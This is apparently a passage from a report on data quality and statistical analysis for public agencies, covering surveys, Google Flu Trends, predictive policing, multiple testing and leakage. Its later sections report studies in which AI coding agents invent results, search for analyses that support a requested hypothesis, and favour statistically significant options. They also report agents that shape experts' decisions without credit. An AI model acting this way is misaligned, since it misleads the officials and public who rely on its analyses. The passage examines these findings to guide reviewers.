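| Share recorded | Correlation 0.005 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 points (400) | 25 points (4) |
| 10% | 0.75 points (4,400) | 7.5 points (44) |
| 50% | 0.25 points (40,000) | 2.5 points (400) |
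| 80% | 0.13 points (160,000) | 1.25 points (1,600) |

Administrative data often cover most of a population, and the bottom row shows how much that helps. But the answer to the agency's question also depends on population size. At a correlation of 0.05, the 80% dataset is as good as a random sample of 1,600. In a town of 20,000 people, a 5% survey reaches 1,000, so the dataset is better. In a city of 100,000, the survey reaches 5,000 and is better if nearly everyone in the sample replies.

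High coverage can also hide an important gap. Meng gives the example of a US Census Bureau project on local employment that used wage records covering more than 90% of the workforce. The records left out every federal employer, a serious omission for anyone studying jobs in Washington.

The formula applies to averages, and Meng treats forecasts about individuals as a harder problem. The formula also can't be used with the dataset alone, because calculating ρ requires the answers of the people who are missing.

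### Three surveys of vaccination

During the American vaccination campaign of 2021, researchers could check survey estimates against the true figure, which is rarely possible. The CDC counted first doses given to adults, while several surveys asked people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count from January to May.

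| Survey | Typical responses | Whom it could reach | Error by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited from postal addresses | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys overestimated vaccination throughout. In April, the Delphi-Facebook figure was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. If the survey's weighting of respondents is ignored, a correlation of about 0.01 in Meng's formula is enough to produce its error in May. The Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

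Delphi-Facebook's organisers had cautioned against reading much into single figures and recommended the survey for comparing places, periods and groups. An agency choosing where to send mobile clinics would want such comparisons. Yet in March each large survey's ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Delphi-Facebook and 0.26 for Household Pulse (1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74. Both surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was growing.

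Some of the error came from unrepresentative respondents. People with no education beyond high school were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample, even after weighting, and in all three surveys people without a degree were less likely to have had the vaccine. Weighting by education would have helped, but Household Pulse did weight by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also mattered. Neither large survey asked about party, and the law forbids the Census Bureau from asking.

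They then reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, as Delphi-Facebook mainly did. This increased the estimate's error by one point, leaving it two points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's estimate was eleven points too high in the same period. So most of the difference between the surveys arose when they recruited respondents, before any weighting. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. Only 21 people in that wave were in this group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

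The CDC count also has errors, and Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%. They also looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, two of which missed the CDC figure, so being small doesn't make a survey accurate.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends also used a very large dataset that people had produced for another purpose. Google built it in 2008 to estimate the weekly percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness one or two weeks before the CDC published that figure.

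The engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and counted how often people typed each one every week from 2003. They tested each query separately by checking how closely its share of all searches followed the CDC percentage in nine regions, using weeks left out of the fitting. These tests required 450 million small models. The engineers then combined the highest-scoring queries, found that the top 45 together fit best, and used the combined share of those 45 as the only input to the final formula.

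The engineers selected the queries without using any knowledge of influenza. They worried that filtering by hand would discard useful queries, and thought that a list unrelated to flu would reveal a faulty method. The 45 queries looked relevant, but "high school basketball" came in the top 100 because its season coincides with the flu season. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 weekly figures to match, some queries were bound to fit by coincidence.

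Over 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that correlation is a weak test here because it ignores constant errors. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

In spring 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. Google revised the model that September and raised the number of search queries it used to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013 the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was at one point more than double the CDC figure, and it placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google revised the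 model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

The most likely explanation for the failure in 2009 is that the training data contained only ordinary winter flu, so the model had partly learned to recognise winter and missed an epidemic that began in spring. Google's engineers blamed the later overestimates on news coverage, which they said led healthy people to search out of curiosity. Critics replied that a burst of news could not explain two years of high estimates, and that an earlier bird flu scare had not caused similar errors. They suspected changes to Google's own search page. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in illness, just as arrears figures could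 change if the housing office redefined arrears. The critics found that searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the model's errors, but they couldn't test the explanation fully because Google never published the list of queries the model used.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that needs no search data and predicts that this week's percentage will equal the latest one the CDC has published. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The comparison used the CDC's final figures, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. With the figures first published each week, where available, the average errors were 0.27 and 0.42, so the rule was still more accurate.

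Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity, which protects a rule from overfitting. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts accurate and asks whether adaptability is the better explanation. One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results favours her suggestion. The successful rule corrects itself every week. An equally simple rule, which repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier, was wrong by 0.73 points and missed the swine flu.

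The search data were still useful as long as they were continually corrected against reports from doctors. Kandula and Shaman trained a random forest to correct Google's estimate, using the previous three weeks of CDC figures and Google estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the winter of 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also closer to the settled figures than the CDC's own first reports, which came out about a week later. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels reduced the average error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Google's engineers had described the system as a supplement to ordinary surveillance.

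### Arrest records and patrols

The CDC's reports gave an independent check for flu, but police departments often have no equivalent for drug crime. An offence enters the arrest records only if an officer discovers it and decides to make an arrest. Arrest counts therefore depend on where police look and what they choose to enforce, as well as where people break the law. Liu and colleagues describe an agency's historical database as containing both past decisions and outcomes.

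In a hypothetical city, two districts each have 200 drug offences a year. The police department has ten patrols, each of which records ten offences a year wherever it works. By habit, six patrols work in district A and four in district B, so the records contain 60 offences from A and 40 from B. If the department trains a model on these records and divides its patrols in proportion to its forecasts, it will again send six to A and four to B. The new records will also contain 60 offences from A and 40 from B, so the model will appear to be exactly right every year.

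The error grows if the department moves one more patrol each year to the district with the higher forecast. The records then show 70 and 30, then 80 and 20, and after four years all ten patrols are in A and the records contain no drug crime in B. The patrols change only which offences the police record, which differs from decision dependency, where the housing office's payments changed what happened to tenants.

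In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur, to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what officers would have done with the forecasts.

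The problem is less severe for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because patrols don't have to discover them. For drug offences, a department could assign a few patrols at random. In the example, if each district had one patrol, each patrol would record ten offences, and the department would have evidence that the two districts were equally affected.

### Experts' choices and data cascades

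Many data problems become apparent only after a system is in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) called the resulting chains of damage "data cascades". They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health and farming in India, East and West Africa and the United States, and 92% had experienced at least one cascade. Common causes included developers making decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field, and poor documentation when data passed from one organisation to another. The 92% applies only to the people interviewed and isn't a failure rate for AI projects, but the causes are a good reason to involve experts in the field before modelling begins.

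Experts also bring their own assumptions to the data. Van Rij, Dekker and Meijer (2024), in *Integrating data, knowledge, and expertise for policy advice*, followed one of the ten Dutch centres that advise municipalities and police on organised crime. Over 13 months they interviewed 19 people and observed eight meetings. In one project, the centre mapped rural areas where criminals might use farm sheds to make or store drugs. The analysts needed help choosing the data. One of them said anyone who just browsed for something interesting would find nothing, because each form of organised crime has different signs.

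The analysts asked policy advisers and other experts which datasets and warning signs to use. A project manager had decided how heavily to weight each sign, and when the interviewer asked about it, he laughed that this made him sound almighty. The analysts turned these choices into a map of hotspots, which colleagues who had not helped make it treated as fact. One person at a meeting remarked that an area must be red "for a reason", but part of the reason was that an expert had already thought such places suspicious.

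In this case it was the data analysts who urged caution. One told the meeting that a red area was vulnerable to crime but that crime wasn't necessarily taking place there, and that the differences between areas were small. Another said advisers were sometimes dissatisfied when inspectors found nothing illegal at a suspicious site, because the result matched neither the data nor the advisers' intuition. If an expert treats every such result as a failed inspection, no inspection can refute the expert's belief. Van Rij and colleagues studied a single centre and didn't measure whether its maps were accurate, so the experts' weights may have been good.

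Google's engineers avoided this kind of bias by leaving experts out of the selection, but their model partly detected winter rather than flu. A better safeguard is to treat each expert choice as a hypothesis. If an adviser believes that sheds owned by recently registered companies are more likely to contain drugs, the centre can write that down, inspect some of those sheds and a random selection of others, and compare the results. It can also redraw the map with equal weights. If most of the red areas change colour, the map depends mainly on the chosen weights.

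### Checks for a reviewer

In computer science, a "datasheet" is a written account of where a dataset came from and what it is fit for. The most informative item in a datasheet is a comparison with an outside source, and a reviewer can apply Meng's formula to that comparison.

Suppose the housing office has records on 8,000 of the city's 20,000 tenants in arrears, and 30% of those in the records have recently lost a job. The office then surveys 400 randomly chosen tenants in arrears, nearly all of whom reply, and finds that 20% have recently lost a job. The survey's standard error is only two points, so the ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With f (the share of tenants recorded) at 40% and σ (the standard deviation of job loss) at 0.4, the gap implies a correlation of about 0.2 between being in the records and having lost a job. The 8,000 records are therefore about as informative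 as a random sample of 16 people for estimating the share of tenants in arrears who have lost a job.

Before anyone trains a model, the reviewer should ask to see:

- **The origin of each field.** Who enters it, at what moment and for what purpose, with the dates on which a form, a definition or the software changed.
- **The missing people.** An estimate of how many people the decision could affect, how many of them are in the records, and how the two groups differ on at least one fact known from an independent source.
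- **The meaning of blanks.** Separate codes for "not asked", "refused", "does not apply" and "not known", and a count of each by year and by office.
- **The values known at the time.** A copy of the records as they stood on the day of each past decision, without later corrections.
- **How outcomes came to light.** The share that officials discovered by looking and the share that others reported, together with a record of where officials looked.
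- **The experts' choices.** Who selected the indicators and weights, what they expected to find, and how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.
- **A simple comparison.** The error of an elementary rule, such as repeating the latest figure, on the same cases as the model.
- **A continuing check.** A budget for a small random sample every year, because a dataset that was representative when the project began may not stay so.

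## Analysing the data: planned tests, pattern search and AI analysts

An agency with good records can still reach a false conclusion if its analysts choose what to test after seeing the results. Suppose the housing office runs its lottery for rent payments separately in 20 neighbourhoods, and the payments make no difference in any of them. A year later, an analyst compares how many winners and losers in each neighbourhood still have their homes.

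### Twenty tests of a false claim

At the 5% level, the chance that none of the 20 comparisons gives a significant result is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the analyst has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If it turns up in the Northside district, colleagues will soon think of a reason why payments work there, such as lower rents, and the reason will sound as plausible as it would if the effect were real.

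If the office had named Northside before the lottery, it would have run one test, with a 5% chance of a false finding. The Northside data and p-value would be the same, but the office would not have counted any other result as a success.

Statisticians can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by that number, so each of the 20 comparisons must meet a limit of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A comparison with enough households to detect a given effect 80% of the time at the 5% limit will detect it only 41% of the time at 0.25%.

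An office that only wants leads to follow up might prefer the method Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. To keep that share at or below 10% in 20 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.5%. She reports that result and all those before it.

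Both methods require knowing how many tests there were, and often nobody does. The analyst may run a single test but choose it because of something she noticed in the data. If families with children seem to have done well, she tests that group, but with different data she might have tested pensioners. Gelman and Loken (2013) called this the "garden of forking paths".

Small decisions also increase the number of possible analyses. The analyst has to decide whether a household that moved to a cheaper flat has lost its home, and whether to count losses after six months or twelve. She must also decide whether to include repeat applicants, adjust for the size of the debt and drop households she can't trace. Five choices with two options each allow 32 analyses. Their results aren't independent, so the 64% calculation doesn't apply to them, but reporting the most favourable of the 32 still raises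 the chance of a false finding above 5%.

### What a registered plan leaves open

An analyst can limit this freedom by registering a plan before seeing any results. The plan is a dated document, filed with a public registry, that names the hypothesis, the households, the outcome and the test. She can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results came from tests she had planned.

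Registration does not improve a bad plan. If the developers of the health-care algorithm had registered a plan to predict costs, they would still have chosen the wrong target. Registration also offers less protection when staff already know the records. A caseworker who has handled Northside evictions for ten years may have seen the pattern before she writes it down as a prediction. A plan to test the prediction on next year's cases is more convincing, because she has not seen them yet.

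A plan in ordinary language also leaves many choices open. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to write code for a five-step analysis of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Their instructions resembled those a manager might give a junior analyst. The code had to combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each department's reappointment rate, test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments and draw a chart. They ran every combination of model, prompting style and settings ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

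The same instructions and settings still produced different estimates, some with positive slopes and others with negative ones. Most attempts that reached the test found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led a reader to report one. The differences arose mainly from how the models prepared the data. Some left out files, and others sorted tied records or handled missing department names differently. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times, with models from at least two providers. Their study used only one task, and the models could not inspect their results and revise the code, which many current tools can do.

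The housing office could close most of these gaps by registering its code as well. An analyst can write and run the whole program on records in which she has shuffled the lottery results. This lets her find awkward cases, such as a household with two application dates, without learning whether the payments worked.

### Sealed test sets and leakage

For a predictive model, the office can ask someone outside the team to hold the test set and score the finished model once. If the developers can keep trying, the score gradually becomes a less reliable measure of accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 400 cases, half of which ended in eviction, and the developers submit 100 models that guess at random. Each model has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the best will typically score about 56%. A developer who reports only that score will seem to have found a weak but real pattern.

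Even a single test is misleading if there is leakage. The housing office's file might contain the date a household entered a shelter, which staff fill in only after the household has lost its home. A model that uses this field will do very well on old cases but fail on new ones, where the field is still blank. Leakage can also occur if one household appears under two application numbers, with one record in the training data and the other in the test set.

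Analysts can cause leakage without using any suspicious field. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 random inputs unrelated to the classes. They pick the 100 inputs that correlate best with the classes across all 50 cases, then test a simple classifier by repeatedly leaving out some of the cases. The average error rate in these tests is 3%, far below the true rate of 50%, because the left-out cases had already been used to choose the inputs. Repeating the selection for each test, using only the remaining cases, removes the problem.

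In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. They sorted the errors into eight types, most of which involve poor separation of training and test data, inputs the model should not have, or test cases unlike the ones of interest. Because they gathered errors that others had already found, their count shows that the problem is widespread but does not measure the share of all papers affected.

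Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models were far more accurate than logistic regression. In one of these papers, the analysts had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. An agency that had bought the complex model because of its original scores would have given up a readable formula for little gain in accuracy.

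They propose that developers complete a form explaining why each type of leakage is absent. This lets others challenge the developers' reasoning, but a reviewer still needs the code and each field's history to check whether the answers are true.

### Many teams, one dataset

Competent analysts also disagree when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant difference and nine did not. The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds (odds ratios of 0.89 and 2.93).

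Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and the estimates again varied widely. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) are most concerned that the variation has no clear source. The factors that Breznau and colleagues identified explained only 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained. So a reader could not have predicted a team's estimate from the main features of its method.

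An agency that commissions one analysis sees one result from such a range. An analyst can show more of the range with a multiverse analysis, which means running and reporting every defensible analysis. In the housing example, she would publish all 32 results. If the payments helped in 30 of them, the conclusion doesn't depend much on her choices. If they helped only when she dropped the untraceable households, the office should find out what happened to those households.

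Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. Including poor ones can make a sound result look doubtful, and leaving out a reasonable one can hide a real disagreement. A list of analytic choices drawn up in advance may also miss some that matter. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 items extracted from one collection of AI-written analyses did not fit the prepared categories. Their system instead builds the list from the code and reports, and marks "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the written report. A person then checks how the system has grouped the choices.

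### Thousands of AI analysts

Many-analyst studies take months or years to organise. They take much less time and effort with AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses of three questions: the question about referees; whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial; and whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that match their declared ideology more closely.

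They specified the quantity to estimate in each case, so the agents could not disagree merely by choosing different quantities, as language models did in Zhang and Coston's test. The agents used four language models released in 2025, and each received one of five sets of instructions. A language model audited the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or other serious faults. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

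| What the instructions told the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Nothing about the hypothesis's plausibility | 23% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for supporting analyses within conventional practice | 53% |
| Search freely until something supports the hypothesis | 57% |

Agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The share that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the last set of instructions than under the first for television news, and 66 points higher for the programmers. The gap was smaller, but still present, among runs that passed the audit. So a manager who asks an agent to find support for a programme can get an analysis that passes a methodological check but that a neutral request would probably not have produced.

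The auditor's verdicts also call for some caution. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four models that the agents used, and it rejected a smaller share of that model's runs (18%) than of any other's. Sonnet may have produced better analyses, or the auditor may have been biased towards methods like its own.

Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a stronger effect from belief alone. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously and gave each a short statement of belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between the estimates of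 human teams with opposite views on immigration.

When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes, the gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear. The agents must have produced this remaining gap through their choices. According to the records of each run, the two groups had almost the same results after the first round. Their estimates moved apart as they chose what to try next, and further apart when they selected a model to report. When a simple model linked immigration to lower support, one agent accepted this as evidence, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

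The amount of searching probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since every agent in the second had 100 results to choose from. The evidence on human analysts is also mixed. Analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly associated with their results in the original referee and immigration studies, but the results of the 42 teams that Miao and colleagues used for comparison did differ by ideology.

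AI agents can favour statistically significant results, as well as results that fit a stated belief. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeated Card and Krueger's study of minimum wages and employment, with a choice of four employment measures and two ways of handling fixed differences between units. The paper reports that agents chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't.

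A reviewer who sees only the final report is unlikely to notice such a search, because a report can be sound in every detail and still be the most favourable of a hundred. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also read each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. These experts often disagreed, so a single expert's pass is weak evidence of quality.

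Miao and colleagues therefore propose an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable path through the analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. Unlike a p-value, which takes the analysis as fixed, it holds the data fixed and reflects how much the result could vary with the analysis. To estimate it, agents run and record many plausible analyses, and the analyst finds where the reported result falls among them. In the immigration study with human analysts, 13.5% of the reported analyses were in the most extreme 5%.

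That figure suggests selective reporting but doesn't prove it, because the m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two coding agents repeated a human many-analyst study. 84% of one agent's models and 60% of the other's used only ordinary least squares, the simplest form of regression, compared with 8% of the human teams' models. A careful human analysis can therefore look extreme because agents rarely use its method, even when it is the only analysis that handles the data correctly.

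AI agents have an advantage for public bodies because they can keep a complete record of their work. An public body can require that this record include every prompt, every fitted model and the reason for choosing the reported model. Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose their prompts just as they disclose code and data.

Clear instructions may also help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a medical example in which an agent could wrongly adjust for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure under study. Adjusting for events that an exposure causes can remove part of its effect from the estimate. The experimenters tried telling the agent to estimate the total effect, and then also pointing out that these measures came later. They conclude that framing may influence an agent less when the user signals which analysis is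 right, though they tested the clearer instructions on only one language model. In the housing office's analysis, an agent would make the same mistake if it adjusted for debts six months after the payment, since reducing those debts is one way the payment could save a home.

### Experts working with an agent

Most agencies would give such an agent to an analyst instead of letting it work alone. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The post is based on a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The practitioners had to use Anthropic's agent Claude Code to find out whether an advisory programme worked and recommend what to do with it.

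The task included four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another was whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. A coin flip determined which option each participant's agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The participants didn't know about the coin flip.

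Participants chose the option the AI agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Those who had stated a preference before the agent argued for either side switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of participants recommended this, compared with 36% otherwise. The main estimate, which adjusts for participants' characteristics, is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.037, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out. Both tests count only effects in the expected direction, and counting both directions would roughly double the p-values. Herdağdelen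 and colleagues had registered this question in advance and present the weaker figure as the main result. If they had been free to choose after seeing both results, they could have reported a significant effect.

When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An official reading such an explanation would reasonably take it for the analyst's independent judgement.

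The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and a good argument is a proper reason to choose one. The trial also used one task and agents instructed to take sides, so it doesn't show how strongly an ordinary agent would lean. But the coin flips made the leans vary between participants. If hundreds of agencies used the same agent with the same lean, their analyses would agree for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

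The trial also does not show that analysts would do better alone. Of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent, six made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

Expertise helps people check some aspects of an AI agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. Experts broke the plan into parts and questioned the output, while novices pasted in what they received. Questioning the output can expose a mistake, but it may not protect against a bias towards one of two sound options, because neither option is a mistake.

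The housing office could ask its analyst to record her choices and reasons before opening the agent. This won't prevent persuasion, since some participants who had a preference still switched, but a supervisor could see each change and ask why. For the most important decisions, a second agent could argue for the other option.

### Stability under changed data and choices

Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier (2020) propose a more general check in *Veridical Data Science*. They ask whether a model predicts well, whether the computation is feasible and well documented, and whether the conclusion is stable. To test stability, the analyst makes reasonable changes to the data and to her own choices, from how she cleans the records to which model she selects, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. She drops models that predict poorly before this test, because a model that doesn't fit the data could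 make the results look unstable.

Suppose the housing office can help 200 of 2,000 households. An analyst ranks them under every combination of four choices: with or without the large landlord's monthly list, arrears defined as four weeks or eight, two treatments of blank fields, and two kinds of model. Taking the top 200 from each ranking gives 16 lists. If 120 households appear on all 16, the office can be fairly confident that they rank near the top on these data. If another 300 appear on only some lists, their order depends on the analyst's choices, and the office might allocate the remaining 80 places among them by lottery.

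Rewolinski and colleagues applied this framework to AI agents in 2026. Agents can also run the checks. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in what the team had not written down. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case. If the estimates had varied widely, the team would have learned which details to specify.

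A model can give the same ranking however blank fields are treated and still predict the wrong outcome, so stability is not evidence that the target is right. Several agents can also reach the same result because they share a tendency from their training data.

### Patterns as a source of hypotheses

Analysts who test only what they thought of in advance miss patterns that nobody expected. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) use an opaque model to find such patterns, then have people turn them into hypotheses. Their example is how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial.

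They first trained a model to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions, but did not reveal which facial features mattered. They then used a second model to generate realistic faces and alter them gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. People who compared pairs of these faces described differences including how well groomed the person looked and how full or heavy the face was.

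Those descriptions were hypotheses that other people could test. A separate group rated real mugshots for grooming and fullness of face, and defendants with higher ratings on either were less likely to go to jail. Neither race and other demographic facts nor the facial features psychologists had already studied explained the association. Without the model, the researchers would have had little reason to ask about grooming.

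The ratings still don't prove that grooming affects judges' decisions. A defendant who looks unkempt may have no fixed address, and a judge may respond to that instead. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary appearance while keeping everything else about the case the same. The Colorado judge who blamed the people in District N had also drawn a hypothesis from a pattern, but he treated it as established.

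The housing office can do the same with its Northside result by registering the claim that payments work there and testing it in next year's lottery. If the claim is false, the chance of another significant result in the same direction is only 2.5%. If it is true, a lottery with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would still miss it one time in five. A miss is more likely with fewer households, so one failed replication in a small lottery is weaker evidence against the claim.

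Replication takes a year here, and rents or benefit rules may change in the meantime. It also repeats any fault in the measurement. If the office loses touch with lottery losers more often than with winners, and records everyone it can't trace as having lost their home, the payments will appear to work in Northside every year.

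## Choosing between an interpretable model and an opaque one

Suppose the housing office has trained two models on the same households, a one-page table of points and a random forest. The random forest ranks the households in the sealed test set slightly better. The office has to decide whether that improvement justifies relying on a model that nobody can read.

Many people expect opaque models to be more accurate. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, for example, warns that machine learning often forces a choice between performance and explainability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that this choice is always necessary. She wants agencies to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones.

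### Rudin's argument

Vendors often respond to complaints about opacity by adding an approximate, after-the-fact explanation of the model's forecasts, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin's first claim is that any such explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the simple model matched the opaque one in every case, the agency could use the simple model and discard the opaque one. If it matches in 90% of cases, for one person in ten it explains a forecast that the opaque model didn't make.

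The two models could make identical forecasts and still use different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica could not see its formula, so in 2016 they fitted one of their own that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race can help a formula imitate a score based only on age and criminal record, because both are correlated with race in the data. ProPublica also found that COMPAS produced more false positives among Black defendants, a finding that did not depend on the imitation.

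A popular method called SHAP divides a person's score among the recorded facts. It starts from the average score, adds the person's facts one at a time, and measures how much each fact changes the expected score. It then averages each fact's changes over every possible order of the facts.

Suppose half of all benefit claimants work irregular hours, half have recently moved house, and the two characteristics are unrelated. Model A gives claimants with both characteristics a 60% risk of error and everyone else 20%. Model B starts at zero and adds 30 percentage points for each characteristic. Under both models, the average score is 30% and a claimant with both characteristics scores 60%. In each case, SHAP attributes 15 of the 30 points above the average to her hours and 15 to her move.

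If she had not moved, however, she would score 20% under model A and 30% under model B. An office that inspects every claim above 25% would then inspect hers only under model B. The SHAP figures are correct for both models, but she can't work out from them whether her claim would have been inspected without the move.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual explanation "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" by changing the debt and running the model again. Rudin objects that the smallest change that matters differs from person to person, and that counterfactual explanations don't help an official combine the score with information from outside the database.

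Her second claim is that opaque models are often little or no more accurate than interpretable ones on records whose fields have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on forecasting electrical failures under the streets of New York, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting them.

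She also offers a reason to expect simple models to do well, based on Breiman's Rashomon effect. If the set of models that come close to the best accuracy is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and an agency has to search for a simple model to find out whether it holds in its own case.

Third, Rudin claims that readable models expose errors. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which she suspects many judges don't know. COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

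### A rule list for rearrest

To find out whether courts needed a black box, Rudin and others built an interpretable alternative to COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this complete model for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
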